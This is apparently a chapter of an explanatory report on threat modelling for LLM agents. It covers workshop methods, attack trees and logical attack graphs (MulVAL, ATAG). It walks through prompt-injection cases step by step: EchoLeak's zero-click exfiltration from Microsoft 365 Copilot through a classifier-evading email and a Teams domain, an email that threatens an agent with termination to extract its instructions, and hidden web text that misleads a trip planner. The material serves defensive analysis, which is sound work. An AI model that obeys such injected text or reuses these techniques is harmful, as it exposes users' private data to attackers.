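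Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, try to identify which untrusted content actually influenced an agent, using records of finished runs. Their tool, NeuroTaint, looks for untrusted content that reappears in different words, affects a decision or returns through memory. On 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, it detected flows from untrusted sources to powerful tools substantially better than FIDES. Because it works after the run has ended, it could help the company investigate a stolen customer list but couldn't stop the email from being sent.

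MemLineage makes a similar estimate while the agent is running. It scores how much each older note contributed to a new one and passes on the untrusted label only if the score is above a threshold. Ouyang and Hou simulated scores that started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each further rewriting, reaching about 0.22 by the fifth. A threshold of 0.30 was safe for one rewriting, but a chain of five needed 0.10 or lower. If scores fall this way, an attacker's text can score below any fixed threshold after enough rewritings. The cautious label is a better basis for blocking a call, even though it will also stop many legitimate emails.

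## Working through attack scenarios by hand

Labels can stop a dangerous tool call only after somebody has decided which harms to prevent. The four-state model started from one known harm, the theft of customer data. With a new agent, a team has to work out what else could go wrong, and talking through attacks together from start to finish is an easy way to begin.

### A workshop in eight steps

Christian Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, describes a procedure for such a workshop. (He is a security architect, not the Schneider who tested data-flow diagrams on students.) He divides an agent into five zones:

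- **Inputs:** everything that brings text into the context, including emails, web pages and tool descriptions.
- **Planning:** the model's interpretation of its goal and its choice of tools.
- **Tool execution:** the calls themselves.
- **Memory:** the current context and anything the program keeps for later tasks.
- **Communication between agents:** the messages that agents send each other.

The finance assistant has the first four. Its eight steps would go roughly as follows.

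*Discovery*

1. The team maps the system to the zones and marks the trust boundaries.
2. It lists every way an attacker could introduce text in each zone. For the finance assistant, these include customer records and saved notes as well as emails.
3. It follows an attack from each entry point through the zones. At each step the team asks what could go wrong, what would prevent it, and what happens if that protection fails.

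*Formalization*

4. The team turns the most serious scenarios into attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps.
5. It tags each step with a risk from OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which leads to published advice on defences.
6. It chooses controls. A table that OWASP published in May 2026 links each risk to requirements in AIUC-1, a standard against which outside auditors certify AI agents.

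*Validation*

7. The team tries to defeat each control. If the employee must approve outgoing emails, what if the employee approves them without reading?
8. It checks every type of session for the lethal trifecta, then uses a list of architectural layers to look for parts that nobody discussed.

Step 6 needs care, because a match in OWASP's table means only that a requirement is relevant. Schneider's example is a control that takes a digital fingerprint of a tool's definition when someone approves it, so that the program can detect later changes. This catches a supplier who rewrites the description, but not one who changes what the tool does without changing the description. AIUC-1 treats this control as optional, so Schneider records the reason for it on the attack tree. Otherwise, a colleague tidying up the controls to match the standard might remove it.

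Schneider finds that the hard part of building an attack tree is choosing the goal. "Attacker compromises the agent" is so vague that teams end up listing every control they know. He has them write an "evil user story" instead, which names an attacker, a goal and a consequence. For the finance assistant, one might be: "As a stranger posing as a customer, I want the assistant to send me the customer list, so that I can send those customers fake invoices."

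The fifth zone matters when agents hand work to each other. In Schneider's customer-service example, a triage agent reads a customer's message and forwards the instructions hidden in it. A transaction agent, which can change accounts, trusts the other agents and carries out the instructions. A reviewer who looked only at the transaction agent might call it safe because it never reads customers' messages directly.

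### AND and OR

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. The attacker must complete all the steps joined by AND, but only one of those joined by OR.

To steal the finance assistant's customer list, an attacker has to get an instruction into the context AND have the assistant query the database AND get the data out through `send_email` OR `open_page`. Blocking the query stops the theft, but blocking only `send_email` does not, because the data can still leave through `open_page`.

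To find the most useful step to remove, a team can list every combination of steps that is enough for the attack to succeed, with none to spare, and count how many combinations include each step. A step that appears in all of them is a choke point. The listing and counting are easy to do by hand for a small tree.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. An outsider could steal data from it by sending one email, without the victim clicking on anything. Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and disclosed the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

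Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' account. The attack went through six components:

| Component | Its job | Why it looks sound alone | How the attack got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection classifier | Block text that gives Copilot instructions | It catches obvious attempts | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
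| Retrieval | Find content relevant to the user's question | It searches only what the user may read | It returned the attacker's email alongside internal data |
| Language model | Answer from the retrieved text | Only employees can question it | It followed the email and wrote the most sensitive data it had into a web address |
| Link filter | Remove outside links from answers | It removes links written in the usual way | It missed links and images whose address is on a separate line |
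| Browser policy | Load images only from approved domains | It blocks the attacker's server | It allowed a Microsoft Teams domain |
| Teams service | Fetch a web address on request | It is a feature on Microsoft's own domain | It requested the attacker's address, with the stolen data in it |

The attacker also needed Copilot to retrieve the email but didn't know what the victim would ask. Ravia's team wrote one long email that repeated the same instructions under many headings, such as employee onboarding and leave of absence, so Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. The team also told the email's "recipient" never to refer to it, citing compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer didn't reveal its source.

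Ravia calls the central failure an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source made the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

Schneider's *Every Component Passed Review* uses EchoLeak to argue against reviewing components one at a time. He imagines a review that approves email ingestion, retrieval, access to the model and the tool connectors because each has suitable permissions and filters. He concludes that the system "moved through legitimate states" until it failed, and that a bug wasn't the cause.

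That is only partly true. A link filter that misses a standard way of writing links has a bug, and a careful review of the filter alone could have found it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) also classifies the Teams step as server-side request forgery, a familiar web flaw in which an attacker gets a server to make requests for them. Schneider's four components don't include the link filter, the browser policy or the Teams service, so some of what his imagined review missed was outside its scope.

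His argument is stronger for the first half of the attack. Retrieval is supposed to return relevant emails, and the model is supposed to use what it receives. The danger came from combining a stranger's text with private data, which someone reviewing either component alone might not consider.

Schneider's slides describe the email's instructions as invisible text, but Ravia attributes the bypass to how the instructions were worded. The difference matters because a filter that looked only for hidden text would have missed an email written like ordinary office correspondence.

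### EchoLeak as an attack tree

The goal is for private data to reach the attacker's server. The attacker needs all six of these steps, so AND joins them:

1. The email gets past the classifier.
2. Copilot retrieves the email, for any one of these reasons (OR):
   - the attacker guessed what the user would ask
   - the attacker sent many emails on different topics
   - the attacker sent one long email covering many topics
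3. Private data is in the same context.
4. The model writes the data into a web address.
5. The address survives the link filter.
6. The address gets requested in any one of these ways (OR):
   - the user clicks a link
   - the browser loads an image through a SharePoint service, AND the user has accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site
   - the browser loads an image through the Teams service

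Ravia's team found the SharePoint route before the Teams one. With three ways to manage step 2 and three for step 6, there are nine ways to carry out the attack. The table shows how many of them each control would stop if it worked perfectly:

| Control | Ways stopped, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| The classifier recognises the email | 9 |
| Outside emails and private data never share a context | 9 |
| The link filter catches every form of address | 9 |
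| Answers cannot contain images | 6 |
| The Teams service refuses outside addresses | 3 |

The first three controls tie, and the tree can't show which of them a company can rely on. Ravia considers an email like this inherently hard to detect because its instructions could be meant for a person. The link filter is also hard to perfect, since several other ways of writing the address got through. Keeping outside emails away from private data is the most dependable of the three, but it would make Copilot less useful for questions that need both.

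The count also treats all nine ways as equally serious. Fixing the Teams service stops only three, but they are the three that need no action from the user. Anyone who ranked controls by the count alone would put this fix last.

Reddy and Gujral made their own table of which defences should stop which parts of EchoLeak, but they ran no experiments to test it. They write that if Copilot never used unknown outsiders' emails to answer questions about internal projects, EchoLeak "fails by design". Yet their table marks a similar defence, using only internal sources by default, as failing against the automatic leak at the end. The tree shows that both can be true, because the defence doesn't stop a browser from loading an image but does block an earlier step that the attack needs.

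EchoLeak suits an attack tree because Copilot, as Ravia describes it, works in a nearly fixed order: it retrieves text, writes an answer and displays it. An ordinary AND node doesn't record the order of steps, so it can't show that opening a web page is riskier after a customer lookup than before one. A data-flow diagram has the same limitation. For an agent that chooses its own steps, a team should note any required order on the tree or check the path against a state model.

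### Which published aid answers which question

Several organisations publish lists that a team can use in a workshop. They overlap a good deal, and it helps to know what each is for:

| Aid | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic threat list | What kinds of attack are there? |
| OWASP's threat decision path | Which of them apply to this agent? |
| OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications | What should we call this risk, and where is the advice on it? |
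| MAESTRO | Which parts of the system have we overlooked? |
| ATFAA | What kind of weakness is this? |

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) lists 17 threats, including memory poisoning, tool misuse and overwhelming the people who approve an agent's actions, and gives example attacks and defences for each. OWASP based the list on a reference architecture and chose not to follow any particular methodology, partly because methodologies can put off newcomers.

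The "threat decision path" in the same document is a questionnaire for reviewers, not a path taken by an agent. It has six yes-or-no questions, and each "yes" brings in a group of threats:

1. Does the agent decide its own steps? (3 threats)
2. Does it rely on stored memory? (2)
3. Does it act through tools, system commands or outside services? (6)
4. Does the system rely on authentication? (1)
5. Does it need people to be involved? (2)
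6. Does it consist of several agents? (3)

For the finance assistant, the answer to the first five questions is yes, so 14 of the 17 threats remain. The questionnaire helps make sure that a team considers each group, but it rules out few threats for an agent with memory and tools.

The Top 10 is shorter and better known, which makes it useful for labelling the steps of a tree. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) gives EchoLeak as the example for its first entry, "Agent Goal Hijack".

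Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced MAESTRO, which divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance
7. the agent ecosystem, meaning the users, applications and other agents around the system

A team lists the threats in each layer, then looks for attacks that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and corrupts the agent's stored data, which poisons the model's next update. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a later playbook, expands Huang's six steps to ten phases and adds seven ready-made cross-layer patterns. In one pattern, a model's invented answer enters the documents the agent retrieves and then leads the agent to misuse a tool.

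Schneider uses MAESTRO's layers only as a final check, because they describe parts of the technology rather than steps in an attack. A team could review all seven without connecting the hostile invoice to the outgoing email, unless it took the cross-layer step seriously. But reviewing the layers can remind the team of questions that a discussion about emails would miss, such as who can alter the logs.

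*Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) presents ATFAA, which sorts nine threats into five domains. Schneider lists these as cognitive architecture, persistence over time, operational execution, trust boundaries and the circumvention of governance, and finds them useful mainly for reporting to managers and compliance staff. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a review of such frameworks, judges ATFAA and its companion list of defences, SHIELD, strongest on infrastructure and trust boundaries and weakest on risks such as behaviour inside the model and web security in the user's browser, both of which EchoLeak depended on.

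### MAESTRO applied to a network monitor

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in another paper called *Securing Agentic AI*, applied MAESTRO to an agent they had built to monitor network traffic. The agent captures data packets, uses a language model to help look for signs of attack, and reports to a dashboard. The researchers identified ten threats, assigned them to layers and scored each from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and exploitability. They multiplied the three numbers to get a risk score of up to 27.

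They then tested two of the threats. To exhaust the agent's resources, they replayed traffic from a recorded attack at 10,000 packets per second. The dashboard normally updated every 7 or 8 seconds, and the gap rose to more than 13 seconds. (Elsewhere the paper gives the normal gap as 5 or 6 seconds, and in one place it describes a roughly thirteenfold slowdown.)

The memory-poisoning attack added 20 false records of serious attacks to the agent's history file. The agent concluded that the network was under heavy threat and began capturing traffic for much longer than its usual half a minute or so, producing huge files that slowed its detection of attacks. False data in one layer had caused a shortage of computing power in another, the kind of link that MAESTRO's cross-layer step is meant to find.

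The study provides good evidence that both attacks can work on this agent, but little evidence about whether MAESTRO is a good way to find attacks. Zambare and colleagues didn't compare MAESTRO with STRIDE or any other method, and they tested only two threats on a single machine. They also edited the history file by hand, so they didn't show how an outsider would reach it.

Their scores may also be less precise than they look. Resource exhaustion received the maximum of 27, but the poisoning threat they tested scored only 9, the joint lowest, because they had rated it hard to exploit. After the test, they described it as a low-effort, high-impact attack. They also placed some threats in different layers in different tables, which suggests that even one team can find it hard to apply the layers consistently.

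### What a workshop can miss

A scenario workshop depends on what its participants can imagine. Schneider's zones and OWASP's lists help them look in more places, but someone still has to think of each step in the attack. Ravia describes "tedious digging" through the domains that Microsoft's browser policy allowed before finding a service that would forward data. A workshop is unlikely to find that service. Software that generates attack graphs can search combinations that nobody thought of, though people still have to supply the facts and rules.

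Workshops also tend to repeat known attacks, since people draw on the incidents they have read about, but that knowledge can help them anticipate new variants. Willison, in a comment also titled *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which a model puts stolen data into a web address. A team that knew those attacks could have suggested most of EchoLeak's tree. At step 7, it could also have asked what would happen if an approved domain forwarded requests elsewhere, and then assigned someone to check the list of approved domains.

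The lack of controlled evidence is a more serious problem. Schneider bases his method on his own consulting work, and he sells assessments that use it. He doesn't report how many attacks it finds, how many it misses or how it compares with STRIDE. He cites a 2024 study by Broccia and colleagues, in which people found attack trees with added defences easy to understand and useful. But people can like a method that misses many threats, as the students in Scandariato and colleagues' study did with STRIDE.

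The workshop lets a team consider a question that a review of single components can leave out. It takes a few hours and people who know the system, but no source code or running agent. Schneider suggests drawing the zones on the first day, talking through one scenario within a week and building an attack tree within a month. He also recommends keeping STRIDE for individual components, which makes sense because EchoLeak combined ordinary component bugs with a failure that appeared only when the components worked together.

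Someone working by hand could probably find the finance assistant's route from the hostile invoice to the outgoing email in one afternoon, and perhaps the slower route through a saved note.

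## Generating attack graphs from rules

Software can look for attacks by trying every combination of the steps that a team has described to it. The result is an attack graph, which shows the ways an attacker can reach a goal from what they already have. The team describes each step separately and the software joins them, whereas in an attack tree the team joins the steps itself, working down from the goal.

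### Whole states and separate facts

Researchers first built attack graphs for computer networks, where an intruder often breaks into one machine and uses it to reach the next. In one early kind, each node is a snapshot of the whole network that records which machines have flaws, which can connect to each other and which the attacker controls. An arrow is an action that turns one snapshot into another. Each yes-or-no fact added to the snapshots can double the number of nodes, as in the finance assistant's four-state model.

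These graphs soon become unmanageable. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) cites an exercise with only five machines and eight exploits, in which the software ran for two hours and produced 5,948 nodes and 68,364 arrows. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) ran a toolkit by Sheyner and colleagues on ten machines with five flaws each and got a graph of 10 million arrows. One cause is that when two steps don't depend on each other, the graph includes both possible orders.

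A logical attack graph has one node for each fact, such as "the attacker can run code on the web server", and its arrows show which facts depend on which. Each snapshot in the five-machine exercise held 229 yes-or-no values, so Ammann and colleagues needed at most 229 nodes. Ou and colleagues write that a graph of snapshots shows "how the attack can happen", while a logical graph shows "why the attack can happen". They generated logical graphs for networks of 1,000 machines, all connected to each other, on a desktop computer with one gigabyte of memory.

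The graph stays small because a rule can apply only once for each way of filling in its variables. Of the rules that Ou and colleagues used, the one that can apply the most times mentions two machines, so it can apply at most about $N^2$ times in a network of $N$ machines. Likewise, a logical graph of an agent needs only a few facts about each tool, no matter how many sequences of calls the tools allow.

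### Facts, rules and a goal

MulVAL, introduced by Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), is the best-known software for making logical attack graphs. It takes three kinds of input, all written in Datalog, a simple logic language.

Facts describe the system as it is. A scanner might report that a web server runs a program with a known flaw, and a firewall's settings might show that the internet can reach that server.

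Rules describe what follows from what. Each has the form

$$L_0 \;\text{:-}\; L_1, \dots, L_n$$

which means that if $L_1$ to $L_n$ all hold, then $L_0$ holds too. One of MulVAL's rules, in simplified form, is `canReach(P, H2) :- runsCode(P, H1), connects(H1, H2)`. If person P can run code on machine H1, and the network lets H1 connect to H2, then P can reach H2. Words that begin with a capital letter are blanks, so one rule covers every pair of machines.

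The goal comes from a policy that lists who may access which data. Any access the policy doesn't allow is forbidden, and the software searches for forbidden access that the facts and rules make possible.

Ou, Boyer and McQueen give an example with three machines:

1. The web server has a flaw and the internet can reach it, so the attacker can run code there.
2. The web server can contact a file server. The attacker can alter files on it either by exploiting a second flaw or by using an overly generous file-sharing setting.
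3. A workstation runs programs stored on the file server. The attacker replaces one of them and gains control of the workstation when somebody runs it.

The conditions within a rule work like AND in an attack tree, and different rules that lead to the same fact work like OR. The software keeps applying rules until it can add no new facts, so nobody has to think of the whole chain. It also records each rule it applies, so a reader can check every step of a path. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) applies MulVAL to attacks that arrive through third-party software.

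### ATAG

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extended MulVAL to applications made of several AI agents. An analyst describes the application with these facts:

| Fact | What it records |
|---|---|
| `inputAgent`, `outputAgent` | Which agent takes the user's request, and which produces the final output |
| `execCode` | A tool that an agent can use |
| `hacl` | Direct communication between two agents, through short-term memory, long-term memory or one agent's output becoming another's input |
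| `dataFlow` | An indirect exchange through a shared resource or store |
| `externalInteraction` | Contact with something outside, such as a website or mail server |
| `llmEngine` | The language model an agent runs on |
| `vulExists` | An attack known to work on that model |
| `missingGuardrail` | A defence the agent lacks, such as input sanitisation |

The `vulExists` facts come from a database that Gandhi and colleagues compiled because no standard catalogue linked attacks to particular language models. It had 44 records on 37 model versions, taken from three papers and the team's own attacks. Each record lists the attack, the model, the tools involved, the kind of harm and, where known, the success rate. One record describes a poisoned document that makes a version of Llama 3 disclose private data, with a 64% success rate.

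They tested ATAG on two applications, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The first plans trips with three agents in a row. One picks the city, the next researches it online, and the last writes the itinerary. The attacker slips an instruction into the request, telling the application to favour a certain blog. Hidden text on that blog recommends a dangerous location as a restaurant, and the itinerary sends the traveller there. ATAG derives this in three steps:

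1. The city agent is open to prompt injection, because it takes the request, lacks input sanitisation and runs on a model with a matching record in the database.
2. The research agent has excessive agency, because the city agent passes it data, it can reach the internet and its model also has a matching record.
3. The itinerary agent can spread misinformation, because it takes data from the research agent and writes the final answer.

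The second application answers email and is closer to the finance assistant. An orchestrator gives work to four other agents, which fetch emails, sort them into categories, rank them by urgency and draft replies. The attacker first sends an email that threatens the sorting agent with termination and asks for its instructions, and the reply contains them. Using these instructions, the attacker sends a second email disguised as an urgent task. The drafting agent then searches the mailbox for recent messages marked "Sensitive" or "Confidential" and replies with their senders, subjects and opening words. ATAG's graph for this application contains six intermediate and final results, including the leaked instructions and the leaked emails.

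### What ATAG's two tests can't settle

Gandhi and colleagues report that ATAG captured every attack path they demonstrated. The graphs were bound to contain those paths because the team had written rules for the same attacks, with conditions that follow them step by step. The tests are good evidence that facts and rules can describe an attack on several agents. They don't measure whether ATAG finds attacks its creators didn't know about, how many real paths it misses, or how many of the paths it generates wouldn't work. Gandhi and colleagues left larger applications to future work.

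The rules can also produce a graph that leads readers to the wrong fix. In the email application, the derivation starts from the orchestrator because it takes the user's request and lacks input sanitisation. If the company added sanitisation there, the starting condition would fail and the path would disappear from the graph. However, checking the user's request would not stop the attack, because the attacker's text arrives in the mailbox.

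Some of the facts don't affect the results. None of the published rules uses the facts about tools, and the rules apply to any kind of communication channel. They therefore treat an instruction in an agent's long-term memory, which could affect next month's tasks, the same as a message that disappears within seconds.

Another problem is that ATAG's rules require a database record that a particular attack works on a particular model. With 44 records for 37 model versions, most models have one record or none for any given kind of attack, and a missing record probably means that nobody has tested that attack on that model. Switching the finance assistant to an unlisted model would make it look safe. If language models are inherently confusable, as David C argues, it makes more sense to assume that any model may follow an injected instruction.

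Each agent's name must be spelled the same way throughout the facts. The published facts for the trip planner call the last agent `itineraryGeneration` in some places and `itineraryGen` in another, perhaps to save space. Datalog treats these as two different agents, so a run on the published facts would never reach the final goal. It would produce a graph with no attack in it, without reporting an error.

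### Deriving the finance assistant's leak

Five facts are enough to derive the theft of the customer list:

| No. | Fact | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `outsiderWrites(inbox)` | Strangers can put text in the inbox |
| 2 | `reads(assistant, inbox)` | The assistant reads the inbox into its context |
| 3 | `canQuery(assistant, customers)` | The assistant can query the customer database |
| 4 | `sendsFreely(assistant, email)` | It can send emails without approval |
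| 5 | `sendsFreely(assistant, pageRequest)` | It can request web pages without approval |

Three rules connect them:

- **Rule A:** `steered(X) :- outsiderWrites(S), reads(X, S)`. If outsiders can write to a source and an agent reads it, outsiders may be able to steer the agent.
- **Rule B:** `holds(X, D) :- canQuery(X, D)`. If an agent can query some data, that data can end up in its context.
- **Rule C:** `leaked(D) :- steered(X), holds(X, D), sendsFreely(X, C)`. If outsiders can steer an agent that holds some data and can send it out unapproved, the data can leak.

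The goal is `leaked(customers)`. The software would derive it like this:

1. Facts 1 and 2 satisfy rule A, giving `steered(assistant)`.
2. Fact 3 satisfies rule B, giving `holds(assistant, customers)`.
3. These two results and fact 4 satisfy rule C, so the customer data can leak by email.
4. The same two results and fact 5 also satisfy rule C, so it can leak through a page request.

Rule B doesn't require the attacker to cause the query. The rules also cover the case where the assistant looks up a customer for a legitimate reason and then reads the hostile email.

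To block the leak, the company has to make at least one fact false in every derivation. Four sets of facts do this with none to spare:

| Facts to remove | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stop outsiders from emailing the department |
| 2 | Stop the assistant from reading the inbox |
| 3 | Take away its access to the customer database |
| 4 and 5 | Require approval for every email and page request |

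The first three sets contain only one fact each, but any of them would make the assistant useless for answering billing questions. The fourth contains more facts but would disrupt the assistant much less. The number of facts is therefore a poor measure of how disruptive a set would be. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research that chose which flaws to patch by minimising the cost of removing every path to an asset.

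These answers also depend on the list of facts being complete. The assistant reads web pages as well as emails, so an analyst should add fact 6, `outsiderWrites(web)`, and fact 7, `reads(assistant, web)`. The leak now has four derivations, one for each pairing of a way in with a way out. Removing fact 1 or fact 2 no longer prevents the leak, because a hostile page can steer the assistant instead. The company would also have to remove fact 6 or fact 7. Removing fact 3, or facts 4 and 5 together, still prevents it.

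Saved notes add a loop. If outsiders can steer the assistant and it saves notes, they can in effect write notes that steer it again later. Ou and colleagues had a similar loop in their network rules, where an attacker who controls a machine can alter its files, and an attacker who can alter its files can gain control of it. MulVAL handles such loops safely because it accepts the conclusions in a loop only if a fact from outside the loop establishes at least one of them.

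That is correct for an assistant whose memory starts out clean, but it can mislead a company that is fixing one already in use. Suppose the company stops all outside emails and web pages from reaching the assistant. The software can no longer derive `steered(assistant)`, so the leak disappears from the graph, but a hostile note saved last week would still be in the store. Until someone checks the notes, the analyst should enter `outsiderWrites(notes)` directly as a fact.

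### When the attacker loses ground

Logical attack graphs are small partly because they assume monotonicity, which means that an attacker never loses anything already gained. Facts can change from false to true but never back, so the software can work in rounds, adding whatever facts the rules allow, and stops after at most $n$ rounds if there are $n$ possible facts. Ammann and colleagues show that for $|A|$ facts and $|E|$ exploits, the work grows no faster than $|A|^2 \cdot |E|$, whereas the number of whole states can grow exponentially.

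They knew that the assumption isn't strictly true. An attacker who forwards traffic through another machine uses up one of its free ports, and an exploit called "code green" patches the vulnerability it used to get in. They argued that a clever attacker can usually work around such losses, in the first case by switching one port between two uses. In more than a year of encoding exploits from training sessions for penetration testers, their laboratory had found none where the assumption was less plausible than in these two. They didn't model what happens when somebody catches the attacker.

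For the finance assistant, the assumption holds within a single task if the program keeps the full context. It can fail when something removes text from that context.

The program may clear the context between tasks. Suppose the company splits the work into two tasks and saves no notes between them. One task reads the inbox and sorts the emails, and the other, started by the employee, looks up customers and writes to them. The rules above still derive a leak because they treat both tasks as the same assistant, which can be steered and can hold customer data. But no context ever contains both the hostile email and the customer records, so the leak can't happen by this path.

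An analyst can fix this by applying the rules to each task instead of to the assistant as a whole. The results become `steered(sorting)` and `holds(answering, customers)`, and rule C no longer applies because it needs both to be true of the same task. The graph grows with the number of task types, which is manageable. If one task can leave notes for the other, the analyst needs to add a rule for the notes, which restores the attack path.

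The program may also shorten the context by summarizing it, as Codex does. The summary might keep or drop the hidden instruction, so the path exists only on some runs. It is safer to leave the path in the graph. The argument about ports applies here too, since an attacker whose instruction is lost can send another email. Sending another doesn't help, though, if the program always keeps the two tasks apart.

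Finally, the employee might stop the task halfway or refuse to send an email. Rules can't contain "not" under monotonicity, so an analyst can't write "unless the employee has refused". ATAG's `missingGuardrail` partly solves this by recording the absence of a defence as a fact, and `sendsFreely` does the same for approval. Neither can record what the employee decides on a particular day. If the analyst treats approval as a complete block, the graph leaves out attacks that a careless employee would approve, but if the analyst ignores approval, the graph includes attacks that an attentive employee would stop.

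### Paths that no rule describes

False paths waste a reviewer's time, but a missing rule is worse because the software can't find an attack that depends on it, and nothing in the graph shows that the rule is missing.

Tayouri and colleagues measured this gap for MulVAL as it stood in early 2022. Among 938 publications that mentioned it, they found 38 that extended it. They then compared all the published rules with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. The rules covered 42 of its 205 entries (about 20%), including half of the 14 techniques for stealing credentials but none of the 16 for controlling compromised machines remotely. The covered techniques were more popular than average, accounting for 34% of the catalogue's links between techniques and known groups of attackers. Tayouri and colleagues still concluded that MulVAL wasn't yet a reliable tool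 for assessing risk.

In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) tested MulVAL against live attackers, having found no earlier tests of attack graphs under realistic conditions. They gave MulVAL a description of a network and the results of a vulnerability scan, then compared its predictions with what the attackers managed in two days. The attackers compromised 29% of the machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to compromise, more than three times the rate for the machines it had classed as vulnerable. Sommestad and Sandström mainly blame errors by the scanner and the way MulVAL interpreted information about flaws, so a graph can be wrong because its input is wrong, even when its logic is sound.

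Language models can now write many of the rules, which used to take experts a lot of time. In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting*, Stevanovic and Wachter (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o draft rules for web attacks and checked the relevant ones by hand. Three ordinary scanners supplied the facts, and MulVAL combined these facts with the rules to build attack graphs. They tested this on 54 web-security puzzles with known flaws, and the median time was 25 seconds per puzzle.

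| Result | Puzzles |
|---|---|
| The graph showed some way to compromise the target | 54 |
| Its paths included every flaw needed for the solution | 28 |
| Its paths included some of the flaws | 2 |
| Its paths included none of the flaws | 24 |

In 24 puzzles, the software found a path to its goal without using the flaw that a solver has to exploit, so a path to the goal is weak evidence that the graph contains the real attack. On average, 84% of the paths were unrelated to the intended solution, though Stevanovic and Wachter note that some might be useful alternatives. Only four puzzles needed two flaws together, the kind of combination that attack graphs are supposed to reveal, and the paths included both flaws in just one of those puzzles. The study doesn't separate mistakes in the rules from mistakes by the scanners. It also measures something different from the 2022 survey, so the two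 percentages don't show whether coverage has improved.

Published reports of attacks are another source of rules. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) describes software that reads such reports, extracts what each step requires and achieves, and turns the steps into rules like MulVAL's. This should help keep a graph up to date with known techniques, but a new kind of attack will have no rule until somebody describes it.

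The software would also have missed the last step of EchoLeak unless it had been given the fact that Microsoft's Teams service fetches any web address it receives, and a rule that such a fetch can carry data out. But once somebody has written the rule, software can check every service on an approved domain against it and combine each one with every way of getting text into the context.

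## Ranking attack paths and testing them

A search for attack paths usually produces more of them than a team can fix at once. Cui's AgentSecGraph, for example, listed 23,866 operations to consider. The team has to decide which paths to look at first and find out which ones an attacker could really use.

### The chance that one email succeeds

A path succeeds only if every step on it succeeds, so its probability is a product. Take the hostile invoice email and some invented figures. The model follows the hidden instruction with probability 0.10. If it does, it looks up the customers with probability 0.5, and if it has done that, it sends the result outside with probability 0.4:

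$$0.10 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.02$$

The last two figures are conditional on the steps before them, so the assistant's ordinary rate of database queries would be the wrong number to use for the second step.

An attacker can send more than one email. If 50 emails each have an independent chance of 0.02, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 0.64$$

The product is useful for comparing defences. If the employee has to approve every outgoing email and approves one in ten of the bad ones, the last factor falls from 0.4 to 0.04. One email then succeeds with probability 0.002, and the probability that at least one of 50 succeeds is about 0.095.

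### Why fifty emails aren't fifty coin tosses

The figure of 0.64 depends heavily on the word "independent". Here are three attackers who all start with a 0.10 chance that the model follows their first email:

| What happens over 50 emails | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Each email has its own independent chance | 0.64 |
| The attacker repeats one wording, which the model either always follows or never follows | 0.10 |
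| After ten emails, the attacker finds a wording that the model follows half the time | 0.99 |

Real attackers can behave like the one in the last row. NIST, the US standards institute, describes tests in which an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than the previous version. When the testers developed new attacks for the upgraded model, they succeeded far more often.

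An attacking program can also learn from experience. In *Evo-Attacker*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one that alters the results that an agent's tools return and remembers which alterations worked. In one setup, it cut a group of agents' score on a coding benchmark from 67.5% to 38.6%, while the most damaging of four earlier attacks cut it to 46.3%.

Repetition helps attackers too, though by less than the formula for independent attempts suggests. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports from the same NIST work that repeating attacks raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, two attempts would give 82%. The gain is probably smaller because the average includes some attacks that nearly always work and others that nearly always fail, and repeating the ones that fail rarely helps.

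Attack success rates change with each new model version. In Motwani's back-office test, the same planted items misled one unprotected model 93% of the time and another only 2%. Success rates like those in ATAG's database therefore apply only to the model version tested.

### Putting the list in order

Risk managers traditionally multiply a threat's impact by its likelihood and start with the highest score. Microsoft argues that this fails for AI systems used at a very large scale, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It recommends ranking threats by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. Frequent failures need automatic controls, while rare but severe ones may be handled through human review.

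One company's finance assistant doesn't operate at that scale, but the advice still suits it because the team can judge fairly well how bad losing the customer list would be, while its figure of 0.02 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

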